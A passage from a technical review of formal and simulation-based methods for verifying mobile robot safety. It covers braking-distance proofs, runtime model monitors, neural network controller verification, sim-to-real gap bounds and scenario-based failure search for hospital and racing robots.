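A robot that obeys all these tests might still never get anywhere. In Mitsch and colleagues' first proof for a straight, empty lane, the controller was free to stay parked. They then removed that freedom. The new controller has to accelerate while it is far from the goal, adjust to a set approach speed as it gets near, and brake once it is inside the goal region. Every run of this controller arrives before a deadline T, provided that

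T > (V_g − v)/A + D/V_g + V_g/b + e

where V_g is the approach speed and D the distance to the near edge of the goal region. The terms allow time to reach the approach speed, drive to the goal, stop and react. For a stationary robot 10 metres away, with an approach speed of 0.5 m/s and the same A, b and e as before, the deadline must be more than 21.1 seconds. The goal region must also be more than 17.5 centimetres long, or the robot might overshoot it.

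Obstacles make progress harder to guarantee. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot can get through a crossing if the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed. Two nurses who stop to talk at a corridor junction break that assumption. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that a safety proof plus ordinary tests of progress is often enough in practice. This seems reasonable, since a robot stuck in a corridor is usually more of a nuisance than a danger.

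### When the floor is wet

Suppose a freshly mopped floor reduces the robot's maximum braking from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s². The last term of the safe distance rises from 0.605 to 0.756 metres, and the total rises from 0.71 to 0.86 metres. A robot that still assumes it can brake at 1 m/s² might accelerate when it is just over 0.71 metres from a wall, and would then hit it at about 0.5 m/s.

The theorem is still true of robots that brake at b, but this robot is no longer one of them. Platzer makes the point by joking that renaming a file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again does not make any car safer.

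Mitsch and colleagues' result for weak brakes covers the wet floor if the engineers allowed in advance for a 20% loss of braking. The robot then has to keep 0.86 metres away from obstacles on dry floors too, and a patch of spilled oil may reduce its braking by more than 20%.

Timing errors can be worse than wet floors. As the first section described, many programmers of open-source robots leave the timing of their controllers to the surrounding software. If a busy computer occasionally takes 0.3 seconds to make a decision instead of 0.1, the safe distance on a dry floor rises to 1.19 metres.

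### Monitors that check the model

The proof holds only while the world fits the model, so it makes sense to check the fit while the robot is working. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor for this from the model, together with a proof that the monitor is correct. A ModelPlex monitor checks whether the model used in the safety proof could have produced the run, whereas the monitors in the previous section check whether the run met a requirement.

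Before the robot operates, a theorem prover turns the hybrid program into a formula of ordinary arithmetic that relates two successive sets of readings. During operation, the monitor only has to substitute the readings into the formula. The formula is true if at least one run of the model leads from the earlier readings to the later ones. If it is false, a fallback such as braking takes over.

The monitor checks commands before they reach the motors. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s, 0.6 metres from a wall, and the controller commands it to accelerate. The command fails the test for *safe*, and the robot brakes instead. The controller therefore doesn't need to be verified, because its unsafe commands never take effect.

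The monitor also compares the robot's motion with the model's physics. If the model assumes the brakes deliver 1 m/s², a robot braking from 1 m/s should be moving at 0.90 m/s after 0.1 seconds. If the reading is 0.92 m/s and the speed sensor is exact, the brakes are delivering only 0.8 m/s² and the model overestimates the braking.

A robot's safety monitor has to check the stopping distance, which gives warning while there is still room to act. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains why it isn't enough to react when the nearest person gets too close. Ordinary software can often stop at an error and try something else, but a robot can't undo its movements, and a collision may be unavoidable well before it happens.

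The monitor is a formula about exact real numbers, but computers round, so it still has to be turned into a program. Platzer describes a tool, VeriPhy, that translates the monitor into machine code, with a proof for each stage of the translation. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, used it to build a reusable safety net for robots that drive from waypoint to waypoint. Its guarantees of safety and progress extend to the machine code, even with an untrusted controller and an untrusted plan, as long as the waypoints are safe and the physical assumptions hold. The assumptions held in their experiments, but there was a trade-off between the robots' compliance with the model and their performance.

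### What a monitor can miss

The most serious gap is in the sensors. Mitsch and Platzer assume that every sensor works and that its error stays within a known bound. If the laser scanner misses someone's outstretched foot, it gives the same readings as it would in an empty corridor. Those readings fit the model, so the monitor detects no problem. A second sensor of a different type might help, but the monitor can't correct for an obstacle that no sensor detects.

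A monitor can also miss small errors that fall within the sensor's tolerance. Suppose the speed readings may be off by 0.02 m/s either way. The reading of 0.92 is then consistent with healthy brakes, because the true speed could be 0.90. The next reading on the wet floor would be 0.84, a drop of 0.08, which is again close enough to the expected 0.10. A monitor that checks only pairs of readings could accept every step until the robot hits the wall.

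Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying forward the range of speeds consistent with all the readings so far. After the first step, this range is 0.90 to 0.92. After the second, it has shrunk to the single value 0.82. At the third, no speed fits all the readings, so the monitor raises the alarm 0.3 seconds after braking began.

A monitor can block a bad command before the robot acts on it, but it can detect weak brakes only after they have failed to slow the robot enough. If it first detects them in an emergency, the robot is already braking as hard as it can. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee for this kind of violation applies only if the fallback takes over where the violation begins. A monitor is therefore more useful if it detects weak brakes at a routine stop, with plenty of room ahead, and the robot then assumes a lower braking rate b for the rest of the corridor.

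Monitors can also raise too many alarms. Platzer's proof about the bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so the monitor derived from it rejects every real ball. Engineers can make the model more tolerant, but then the robot has to keep larger distances and go more slowly. Even after a justified alarm, the fallback may not be safe, since a robot that stops suddenly can be a hazard.

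### Which methods researchers use on which robots

Model checking dominates the published work, appearing in 130 of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues surveyed. Only 24 papers used monitors during operation, and 18 used theorem proving. Seventeen generated a robot's plan directly from its requirements, and 15 generated a controller that way. Thirty-one combined several methods, a share that has grown from 13% in an earlier survey to 17%. Azaiez and colleagues searched for model checking, monitoring and theorem proving by name, so they may have undercounted other approaches. They included only robots that can travel, which excludes an arm bolted to a factory floor.

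Azaiez and colleagues leave the breakdown by application to a later paper. The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues does match methods with robots, although it is older. Some of its examples are:

| Method and tool | Robot or task |
|---|---|
| Model checking with SPIN | Certifying pilotless aircraft |
| Probabilistic model checking with PRISM | Swarms of robots that forage together |
| Model checking of state machines with clocks, using UPPAAL | Transport robots, an outdoor learning robot and a storytelling robot |
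| Model checking with MCMAS | Underwater vehicles |
| Differential dynamic logic with KeYmaera | Ground vehicles avoiding obstacles |
| An extension of that logic with KeYmaeraD | Control algorithms for surgical robots |
| Computing every position a vehicle could reach | Two self-driving cars facing a wrong-way driver |

Model checkers tend to suit proofs about decisions, such as when a robot should set off or which robot in a swarm should fetch something. Theorem provers are more common when the proof must include motion. In the 2025 survey, 117 papers described the robot as a set of states and transitions, while only 12 used differential equations and three used dynamic logic. Most of these proofs therefore probably provide little evidence about whether a robot can stop in time. A hospital whose supplier advertises a "formally verified" robot should ask whether the proof covers the brakes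 and what braking performance it assumes.

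## Proofs for neural network controllers and how they held up on hardware

A learned policy has no written rules to inspect, but a trained neural network is still a fixed mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs about networks, can therefore try to settle whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the question as

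∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

where N is the network, P describes the allowed inputs and Q the forbidden outputs. For example, P could be "the nearest person is within 1 metre" and Q "the commanded speed is above 0.8 metres per second". If the verifier shows that no such x exists, the network obeys the speed limit for every input in that range. This can take a very long time. The problem is NP-complete, so with every known method the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

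### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a tiny network sets the robot's speed v from its distance d to the nearest person, using two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, d)
h₂ = max(0, d − 0.5)
v = h₁ − h₂

Each neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, as most neurons in these networks do. We want to prove that v never exceeds 0.8 when d is between 0 and 1.

Bound propagation pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so v can be at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is above the limit, but it doesn't prove that the network breaks the rule. The network can't output 1, because h₁ = 1 requires the robot to be 1 metre from the person, while h₂ = 0 requires it to be at most 0.5 metres away.

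One remedy is to split the range and bound each piece separately, a method called branch-and-bound. For d between 0 and 0.5, v is at most 0.5. For d between 0.5 and 1, the bound is still 1, so the verifier splits that piece again. The bound is 0.75 − 0 for d between 0.5 and 0.75, and 1 − 0.25 for d between 0.75 and 1. Both equal 0.75, which completes the proof.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a linear formula in d instead of a pair of numbers. In this range h₁ equals d, and h₂ is never less than d − 0.5, so v ≤ d − (d − 0.5) = 0.5. This proves the limit without splitting. In a network with thousands of neurons, even these linear bounds are often too loose, so verifiers combine them with splitting, a method called branch-and-bound. They may split on whether a particular neuron's output is zero or positive, because a network can have too many inputs to divide the range of each one.

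### Following the network and the robot together

Limiting a robot's speed near people doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them, because each command moves the robot and changes the network's next input. Closed-loop reachability analysis therefore tracks the network's commands and the robot's motion together. Starting from a range of possible states, the verifier bounds the commands the network could give, uses a model of the robot's motion to enclose every state that could come next, and checks that none is unsafe. It then repeats these steps from the new range.

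The enclosures tend to grow. Suppose the robot above starts between 0.8 and 1 metre from a wall and drives straight at it, updating its speed every half second and treating the wall as it would a person. The middle column shows the result if the verifier bounds the speed exactly but then discards the speed's dependence on the distance.

| Time (s) | Computed distance (m) | True distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
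| 0 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| 2.0 | −0.125 to 0.325 | 0.075 to 0.125 |

After two seconds the computed range includes a collision, although the robot is still at least 7.5 centimetres from the wall. The calculation allowed a robot at 0.3 metres to move at the speed meant for 0.5 metres, and the next step started from a range that was already too wide. A range that is too wide can cause a false alarm, but it still includes every collision the model allows.

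Verifiers reduce the growth by tracking how the variables are related, or by splitting the starting range into narrow slices. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that computes how far the next states can extend in each of several directions. These limits define a flat-sided shape around those states, and the next step starts from that shape. One of the paper's test problems is a quadrotor drone described by six variables.

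### A racing car in 2019

An early attempt to apply such a proof to hardware used the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer it through corridors with right-angled turns, using only the distances from a laser scanner. At a fixed throttle, the car's top speed was about 2.4 metres per second. They set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range could drive for seven seconds without coming within 0.3 metres of either wall. Seven seconds is long enough to take the first corner and get about halfway down the next corridor.

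The verifier completed this proof for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 laser rays. It had to cut the starting range into slices 0.2 or 0.5 centimetres wide, which took an average of 1 to 2.5 hours each. With 41 rays, two of the 100 slices were still unfinished after 24 hours, and with 61 rays the attempts failed. A full scan has 1,081 rays. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went on the model of the car and its laser, because a ray near a corner might hit any of several walls and the verifier had to follow each possibility separately.

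Ivanov and colleagues then drove all twelve 21-ray controllers in a real corridor with the same dimensions, ten times each with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them bare. Grouped by how the proof had gone, the safe runs were:

| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces bare |
|---|---|---|
| Five proved in 0.5 cm slices | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Two proved only in 0.2 cm slices | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
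| Five without a completed proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance when the surfaces were covered. In these figures, however, the controllers with a proof scored 91%, barely better than the 90% for those without one. An unfinished proof doesn't show that a controller is unsafe, so perhaps most of the twelve drove well in the modelled corridor.

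With bare surfaces, the difficulty of a controller's proof was a better guide to its safety than whether the proof succeeded. The verifier needs narrower slices when small changes in a network's input cause large changes in the car's path, and the two controllers that needed them almost always crashed their cars. But the training algorithm may explain the difference. The five controllers in the top row were all trained with TD3, and a sixth TD3 controller was safe in nine of its ten runs with bare surfaces, even though the verifier software had crashed while checking it.

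Faulty laser readings caused the crashes. When a surface reflected a ray away, the scanner registered no obstacle in that direction. Deleting five rays near the corner in simulation reproduced the pattern fairly well, but Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that coped with such faults. The proofs were still correct, but only for a corridor where every ray returns to the scanner.

### What verifiers can handle now

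Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, mostly at checking properties of the network alone. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest with eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists eleven teams and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

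The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, but the problems for large networks cover very small ranges of inputs. A typical problem is to check whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the brightness of each pixel changes slightly. In one set of problems, about robots that recognise objects indoors, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, a range that a moving robot would leave almost immediately.

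Control problems cover wider input ranges but use much smaller networks. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the contest have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Another set of problems concerns safety certificates for control systems, which must hold over the entire range of states. The networks in that set have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

Closed-loop problems are also still small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate contest for them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses nine problems from the contest's 2025 edition, the largest of which has 12 state variables and a controller with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 neurons. That controller is about the size of the networks Ivanov and colleagues verified. The study converts continuous motion into discrete steps, so its proofs don't cover the motion between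 steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes a car with four state variables and an aircraft with six. None of these test problems resembles a hospital robot that steers by camera and takes spoken orders, though they don't set an upper limit on what can be verified.

The verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The tool in fourth place had 94 such results, and the winner had one. Ladner and colleagues hope future tools will output proofs that another program can check. Until then, the verifiers' results deserve somewhat less trust than those of KeYmaera X, whose small core checks every step of a proof.

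### Verifying a small part of a large controller

Corsi and colleagues avoid the size problem by verifying only the last part of the controller. Their framework, FEARL, divides the controller into two networks. A large model interprets images and instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. A small safety module takes the context and the readings of a few safety sensors, and chooses the action. This module has two layers of 32 neurons, which is small enough to verify.

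In their indoor navigation task, the robot can turn left, turn right or go forward. Its safety sensors are 11 laser rays spread over the 180 degrees in front of it, and the requirements are five rules about the ray readings. For example, if the rays straight ahead all read less than 0.2 metres, the robot must not go forward. If the rays on the left all read less than 0.2 metres, it must not turn left or go forward. Each rule has to hold for every possible context, so the safety module follows the rules even if the large model completely misreads the scene.

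The safety module doesn't satisfy the rules everywhere, so the verifier uses a probabilistic method, ε-ProVe, to mark out a region of inputs where it does. In the simulated tasks, Corsi and colleagues allowed violations in at most 0.5% of the certified region, with 99.99% confidence. The method certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the possible inputs and took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes.

When an input falls outside the certified region, a small program called a shield checks the robot's action against the rules as it runs and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Actions for inputs inside the region go through unchecked. In simulation, the shield eliminated violations in every task while changing at most 1.13% of actions. These changes usually had little effect on the success rate, but with one off-the-shelf large model it fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

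Corsi and colleagues then moved a policy trained in simulation, without retraining the policy, to a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot had to reach marked areas in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, following instructions in ordinary language. To keep the computation manageable, they used a much smaller sample of points for the certificate, which reduced its confidence to 97.6%. The certificate covered 77.1% of the possible inputs.

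| 18 episodes on the real robot | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Collided | 0% | 27.8% |

The shield replaced 7.8% of actions, far more than in any of the simulated tasks. The real space was much smaller than the simulated one, so the robot was probably near an obstacle more often. Although 77.1% of all possible inputs were certified, a robot in a tight space may spend most of its time in the other 22.9%.

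The percentages without the shield correspond to five collisions in 18 episodes. If the shield had made no difference, all five collisions would have had about a 2% chance of happening in the unshielded runs, so the shield very likely helped. The evidence that the shielded robot is safe is much weaker, because a robot that collided in one episode out of ten would still have about a 15% chance of completing 18 without a collision. All the episodes took place in one small indoor space, so they provide little evidence about other spaces.

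### What the certificate assumes about the sensors

The certificate guarantees only that the action suits the sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues say the guarantee carries over to hardware if the safety sensors are properly calibrated, but good calibration isn't enough, because when a ray has no valid reading, their software records it as 3 metres, the maximum. The robot therefore treats a surface that returns no signal as open space, much as the racing cars did, and could drive into a glass door while obeying all five rules.

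The robot could also miss a thin object. Eleven rays over 180 degrees are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 centimetres at a distance of 0.2 metres. The pole of a drip stand could fit between two rays. A tabletop above the plane of the laser would not appear in the scan.

The certificate also doesn't cover the robot's motion. It treats each action separately and doesn't prove that the robot can stop within 0.2 metres. In the simulator, the robot moves at most about 6 centimetres per action, so that distance seems sufficient. A faster robot would need a larger distance, which the previous section shows how to calculate. Recording missing readings as 0 instead of 3 metres would be safer, but the robot might then stay still whenever its laser got no return from a distant wall.

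### Carrying a simulated margin over to the real robot

Some simulated results carry over to hardware even though the simulator is imperfect. Suppose the real and simulated robots start in matching states and their positions never differ by more than g:

‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t)‖ ≤ g at every time t

If the simulated robot always stays at least m from an obstacle, the real one always stays at least m − g away, because a shift of g can bring it at most g closer. The real robot is therefore guaranteed not to collide if m is larger than g.

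The same subtraction works for the robustness scores described earlier. One example run had to stay more than 0.5 metres from people and passed with a score of 0.12 metres. If g is 0.08 metres, the real robot passes by at least 0.04 metres. If g is 0.15 metres, the real robot could pass or fail. This assumes that the people are in the same places in the simulated and real runs. If their positions could differ by up to 0.05 metres, the engineer has to subtract that too.

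Finding g exactly would require comparing the robot with the simulator in every possible state, so Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) estimated it by sampling in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They sent a small wheeled robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state one time step later with the model's prediction. They did this 600 times and took the largest error as g. If more than 0.5% of errors exceeded this value, the chance of 600 samples missing all of them would be at most 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. They could therefore be 95% confident that at least 99.5% of errors were within g.

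Their g came to 0.198. It combines position error with heading error, which is measured in radians, so it can't simply be subtracted from a clearance in metres. The robot's top speed was 0.2 metres per second and each step lasted 0.033 seconds, so it could travel less than a centimetre per step. Most of the 0.198 was therefore probably heading error.

It also covers only one step, and errors accumulate. If the model is off by 1 millimetre per step and nothing corrects the error, the difference could reach 20 centimetres after 200 steps. If the controller steers back towards its planned path and removes a tenth of any existing difference at each step, the difference never exceeds 1/0.1 = 10 millimetres.

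Akella and colleagues allowed for accumulation by adding a random error of up to g at every simulated step. They then looked for controllers that, with 95% confidence, would succeed in at least 99% of random obstacle layouts. The chosen controllers succeeded in 40 further runs on the wheeled robots and 10 on a four-legged robot, with no tuning on hardware. These results are encouraging, but the simulated errors were random rather than worst-case. The guarantee also allows 0.5% of steps to exceed g. At that rate, if the errors were independent, only about 37% of 200-step runs would stay within g throughout.

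### Gaps that depend on the robot's state

A single g has to cover the worst state, which makes it needlessly large everywhere else. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replace it with a function γ(x, u) of the robot's state x and the command u:

|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

Here f is a simple mathematical model's prediction of the next state, f̂ is the result in a detailed simulator, and i indexes one variable, such as the position along a wall. A neural network learns γ from a dense grid of sampled states and commands. To cover the points between the samples, Sangeerth and Jagtap add an allowance based on how fast the gap between f and f̂ can change. They estimate that rate from data too, so the bound fails if the gap changes faster somewhere than they estimated.

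The allowance can be large. For a wheeled robot that can move up to 0.3 metres along each axis per step, the gap learned from the samples was at most 0.11 metres on one axis and 0.08 on the other. Putting the published constants into the formula gives an allowance of about 0.2 metres on each axis, which is larger than the gap itself. A denser grid would reduce the allowance, but collecting the data and training the network already took about a day and a half. The result was still useful, because a controller designed with the gap included reached its target in the detailed simulator, while one designed for the simple model alone hit an obstacle.

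That method assumes the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and command. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) added random variation to the simulator and tested a controller designed with an earlier gap function that makes this assumption. It collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. They then bounded the gap between the model's prediction and the simulator's average result, and a controller designed with this bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

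The formal guarantee for the new controller, which holds with a probability of 95.95%, covers only the average path. A robot that swerved 30 centimetres to the left in half its runs and 30 centimetres to the right in the other half would have a straight average path. The 1,000 clean runs are therefore better evidence about individual runs than the theorem is.

Both studies compare a mathematical model with a simulator and leave comparison with the real robot to future work. A complete argument would need a second bound, on the gap between the simulator and the real robot, and would have to add the two bounds. Unlike Akella and colleagues' single number for the gap, the methods that let it vary by state haven't yet been tested against a real robot.

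### Whether a measured gap holds elsewhere

A g measured in one place is useful in another only if the errors are similar there. Akella and colleagues' statistics cover new errors from the same source as the samples. They checked this by taking 2,400 measurements, and the g from the first 600 exceeded 99.5% of them. But all 2,400 came from the same robots in the same arena, so the check didn't test whether g would hold in a new place.

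The value of g can change with the floor. On the wet floor in the previous section, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would need 12.5 centimetres more to stop than a dry-floor simulation predicts. A g of 5 centimetres measured on dry floors would be too small there, however many trials it was based on.

The racing cars are a more troubling example. Uncovering the reflective surfaces reduced the share of safe runs from 91% to 63% in a corridor with the same dimensions. The coverings can hardly have changed how the cars responded to steering commands. If Ivanov and colleagues had measured g as Akella and colleagues did, by giving random commands and recording the motion, they would probably have found the same value with and without the coverings. The premise that g holds elsewhere would have been true, but the cars would still have crashed more often because the controller received readings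 that never occurred in the simulation.

Engineers therefore need to measure the gap over complete runs in which the robot relies on its own sensors, or bound the sensor error separately. A bound works for small errors in distance, but a missing ray can make a wall half a metre away register as 5 metres of open space, an error too large for any practical safety margin to cover.

Engineers could test whether g carries over by measuring it in four hospital corridors and checking it in a fifth with a different floor and more glass. If it doesn't hold there, they need either a larger g or a narrower operating domain. A runtime monitor can keep checking the gap after the robot enters service. A monitor that checked only motion would have missed the racing cars' problem, because the cars could move exactly as predicted towards a wall the laser had not detected.

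## Building simulated scenarios and searching them for failures

Formal verification tools can't yet check a complete hospital robot with cameras and spoken orders, so its developers rely heavily on simulated runs. The main difficulty is choosing which cases to run, because most are uneventful.

### From a sentence to a test case

An engineer first describes a situation in words, such as a robot driving along a corridor while someone walks out of a side doorway and crosses its path. They then replace the vague parts with parameters and give each one a range. The pedestrian might walk at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second and set off up to 30 seconds after the robot. Engineers who test self-driving cars call a description with ranges like these a logical scenario. Choosing one value for each parameter turns it into a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run and monitors can check.

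A test bench automates these steps and typically has four parts. The generator chooses the parameter values. The driver sets up the simulator and controls the movement of people and objects near the robot. The checker runs the monitors, and the coverage collector records which situations the runs have exercised. At each step of a run, the simulator sends sensor readings to the robot's software, receives a command and advances the simulated world by a short time, such as 0.05 seconds.

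The generator can also use earlier results to choose the next case. *ISS-Scenario* (Li, Qin and Widdershoven, 2024) describes a test bench for the driving simulator CARLA that either picks values at random or searches for dangerous ones. The bench logs every test so that developers can replay accidents.

Building the simulated environment can take more work than any other part of simulation testing. Ortega, Parra and colleagues (2024), in *Composable and executable scenarios for simulation-based testing of mobile robots*, analysed interviews with 14 specialists in indoor navigation. Many thought 3D modelling was too slow to be worthwhile, and the worlds they did build were mostly bare walls. The team therefore made tools for adding features such as doors to an existing floor plan. A small set of tests with these tools exposed errors in a publicly available navigation configuration that had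 gone unnoticed even though people had often used it.

### Scenario languages

Specialised languages let engineers write a scenario once and generate many cases from it. In Scenic, they can define an object's position as a probability distribution and add conditions, for example that a trolley must be within two metres of a door and face the wall. A program then generates scenes that satisfy the conditions.

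OpenSCENARIO 2, a standard from the car industry, deals more with how events unfold. It describes actors and their actions, which can happen in sequence or at the same time. Pasch, Mirus and colleagues (2024) adapted it for mobile robots in *Scenario Execution for Robotics*. In one of their scenarios, a small wheeled robot drives through a maze. When it comes within 0.4 metres of a chosen point, the script drops a box in front of it. The test fails if the robot doesn't reach its goal within 120 seconds. They also ran a two-robot scenario both in simulation and on hardware, with few changes to the file.

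### Random runs, grids and recorded incidents

With random sampling, the generator draws a value for each parameter, runs the case, records the result and repeats. If it draws values as often as they occur in the real corridor, the share of failed runs estimates how often the simulated robot would fail there.

Finding a rare failure takes many runs. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure at least once therefore requires about 300,000 runs. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each, so running 300,000 of them would take one computer more than seven years.

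A grid covers every combination of a few values chosen for each parameter. Pasch and colleagues' software can generate one from lists of values. They combined eight levels of laser-scanner noise with eight rates of missing readings, giving 64 cases. A grid shows clearly how each parameter affects the result, but it can miss a failure that occurs only between the chosen values. The share of failed cases also isn't a failure rate unless the engineer weights each case by how often it occurs.

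Engineers can also rebuild an incident in simulation from a robot's logs. MazraehKhatiri (2026) first developed the program Surrealist for drones in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*. It adjusts simulated obstacles until the simulated flight resembles the recorded one, then varies them to make the flight harder. Unlike a replay of the recorded sensor data, a reconstructed scene can respond when new software turns the robot a different way. These tests start from real events, but logs contain only the kinds of problems the robot has already encountered.

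### Searching for a failure by hand

Falsification is a search for a run that breaks a requirement. The search usually tries to minimise the robustness score, which is the margin by which a run passes. A simple version works like this:

1. Run one case and compute its score.
2. Change one parameter and run the new case.
3. Keep the change if the score fell, and otherwise undo it and try another.
4. If no change helps, try smaller ones.
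5. Stop when the score is negative or the time runs out.

Suppose the robot starts 16 metres from the point where its path crosses the pedestrian's. It drives at 0.8 metres per second, so it arrives after 20 seconds. Parked linen trolleys hide the pedestrian, so the robot doesn't slow down. The pedestrian starts 3 metres from the crossing point, waits s seconds and then walks at w metres per second. The robot must stay more than 0.5 metres from the pedestrian.

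When the robot reaches the crossing point, the pedestrian has walked w(20 − s) metres. Since both of them keep moving, the smallest distance between them is

d = 0.8 × |3 − w(20 − s)| / √(0.8² + w²)

provided the pedestrian is walking at that moment. The score is d − 0.5.

| Run | Walking speed (m/s) | Delay (s) | Smallest distance (m) | Score (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 6.87 | 6.37 | Starting point |
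| 2 | 1.0 | 14 | 1.87 | 1.37 | Keep the longer delay |
| 3 | 1.4 | 14 | 2.68 | 2.18 | Undo the higher speed |
| 4 | 0.6 | 14 | 0.48 | −0.02 | Failure found |

Smaller steps would lead to a delay of 15 seconds, when the two reach the crossing point together. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, failures occur only with delays between 16.2 and 17.8 seconds, so a grid with delays of 0, 5, 10 seconds and so on would have missed them all.

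One of the four runs failed, which shows only that the simulated robot can fail, and how. The search steered towards failures, so this result doesn't imply a 25% failure rate. If every speed and delay in the ranges is equally likely, about one case in 18 fails. The rate in a real corridor depends on how people walk there.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may have got stuck. If the pedestrian sets off at 25 seconds, the robot has already gone by and the smallest distance between them is 3 metres. Setting off at 24 or 26 seconds gives the same score, so the scores don't show which way to adjust the delay. Starting the search from several different cases helps. A genetic algorithm also helps, because it keeps a population of cases, discards those with the highest scores, and combines and alters the rest.

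### Likely failures and their total probability

A search for the lowest score may produce a bizarre accident that will never happen in a hospital. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure (Kim, 2026, *ROBOGATE*).

At each moment of a run, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a missing laser reading. It earns a large reward if the robot fails and loses points for each disturbance, with more points lost for less probable ones. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with more probable disturbances. For instance, if both made the robot fail, a single stumble with probability 1 in 1,000 would score higher than three missing laser readings in a row with probability 1 in 100 each, which have a joint probability of 1 in a million if they are independent. Developers can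 use the failures it finds to decide what to fix first. The search doesn't measure the robot's overall failure rate, because many other sequences of disturbances may also end in failure.

Importance sampling estimates how often the robot would fail in normal use. The engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects for this by weighting each failed run by p/q, where p is the probability of its conditions in normal use and q is their probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

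Suppose a child runs into the corridor during one delivery in 10,000. The engineer simulates 1,000 deliveries and includes a running child in half of them. The robot hits the child in 50 runs and has no other failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary random sampling would need about five million runs to produce 50 failures.

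The estimate assumes one child in 10,000 deliveries, a figure that has to come from watching real corridors. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the failure rate is ten times higher. Importance sampling can also badly underestimate the risk if the robot fails in other situations that the engineer didn't think to make more common in the simulation.

### Surrealist at ANYbotics

The study of Surrealist at ANYbotics is some of the best public evidence on how such a search works in a company. In a pilot, Khatiri and colleagues had the company's four-legged robot walk 10 metres past obstacles in five hand-made layouts, including a narrow corridor and a pair of boxes. Surrealist then moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible.

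They first generated 429 tests against an experimental navigation program, A. It succeeded in 40.3% of them, and a safety stop ended another 42.2%. Program A had particular trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. It either went too close to the obstacles or did not enter a gap that was wide enough. A newer program, B, succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests.

That comparison is biased towards B, because the tests came from a search for A's weaknesses. Khatiri and colleagues therefore generated another 422 tests against B, and its success rate fell only to 68.3%. B seems to be the better program, though we can't predict from either percentage how often it would succeed in a factory.

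The test results from the six-month deployment that followed are confidential, so the remaining evidence is the engineers' survey mentioned in the first section. Only three of the eight engineers had used the software, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. Half found its scenarios harder than their usual hand-made tests, and one said they would not release a new navigation algorithm without it.

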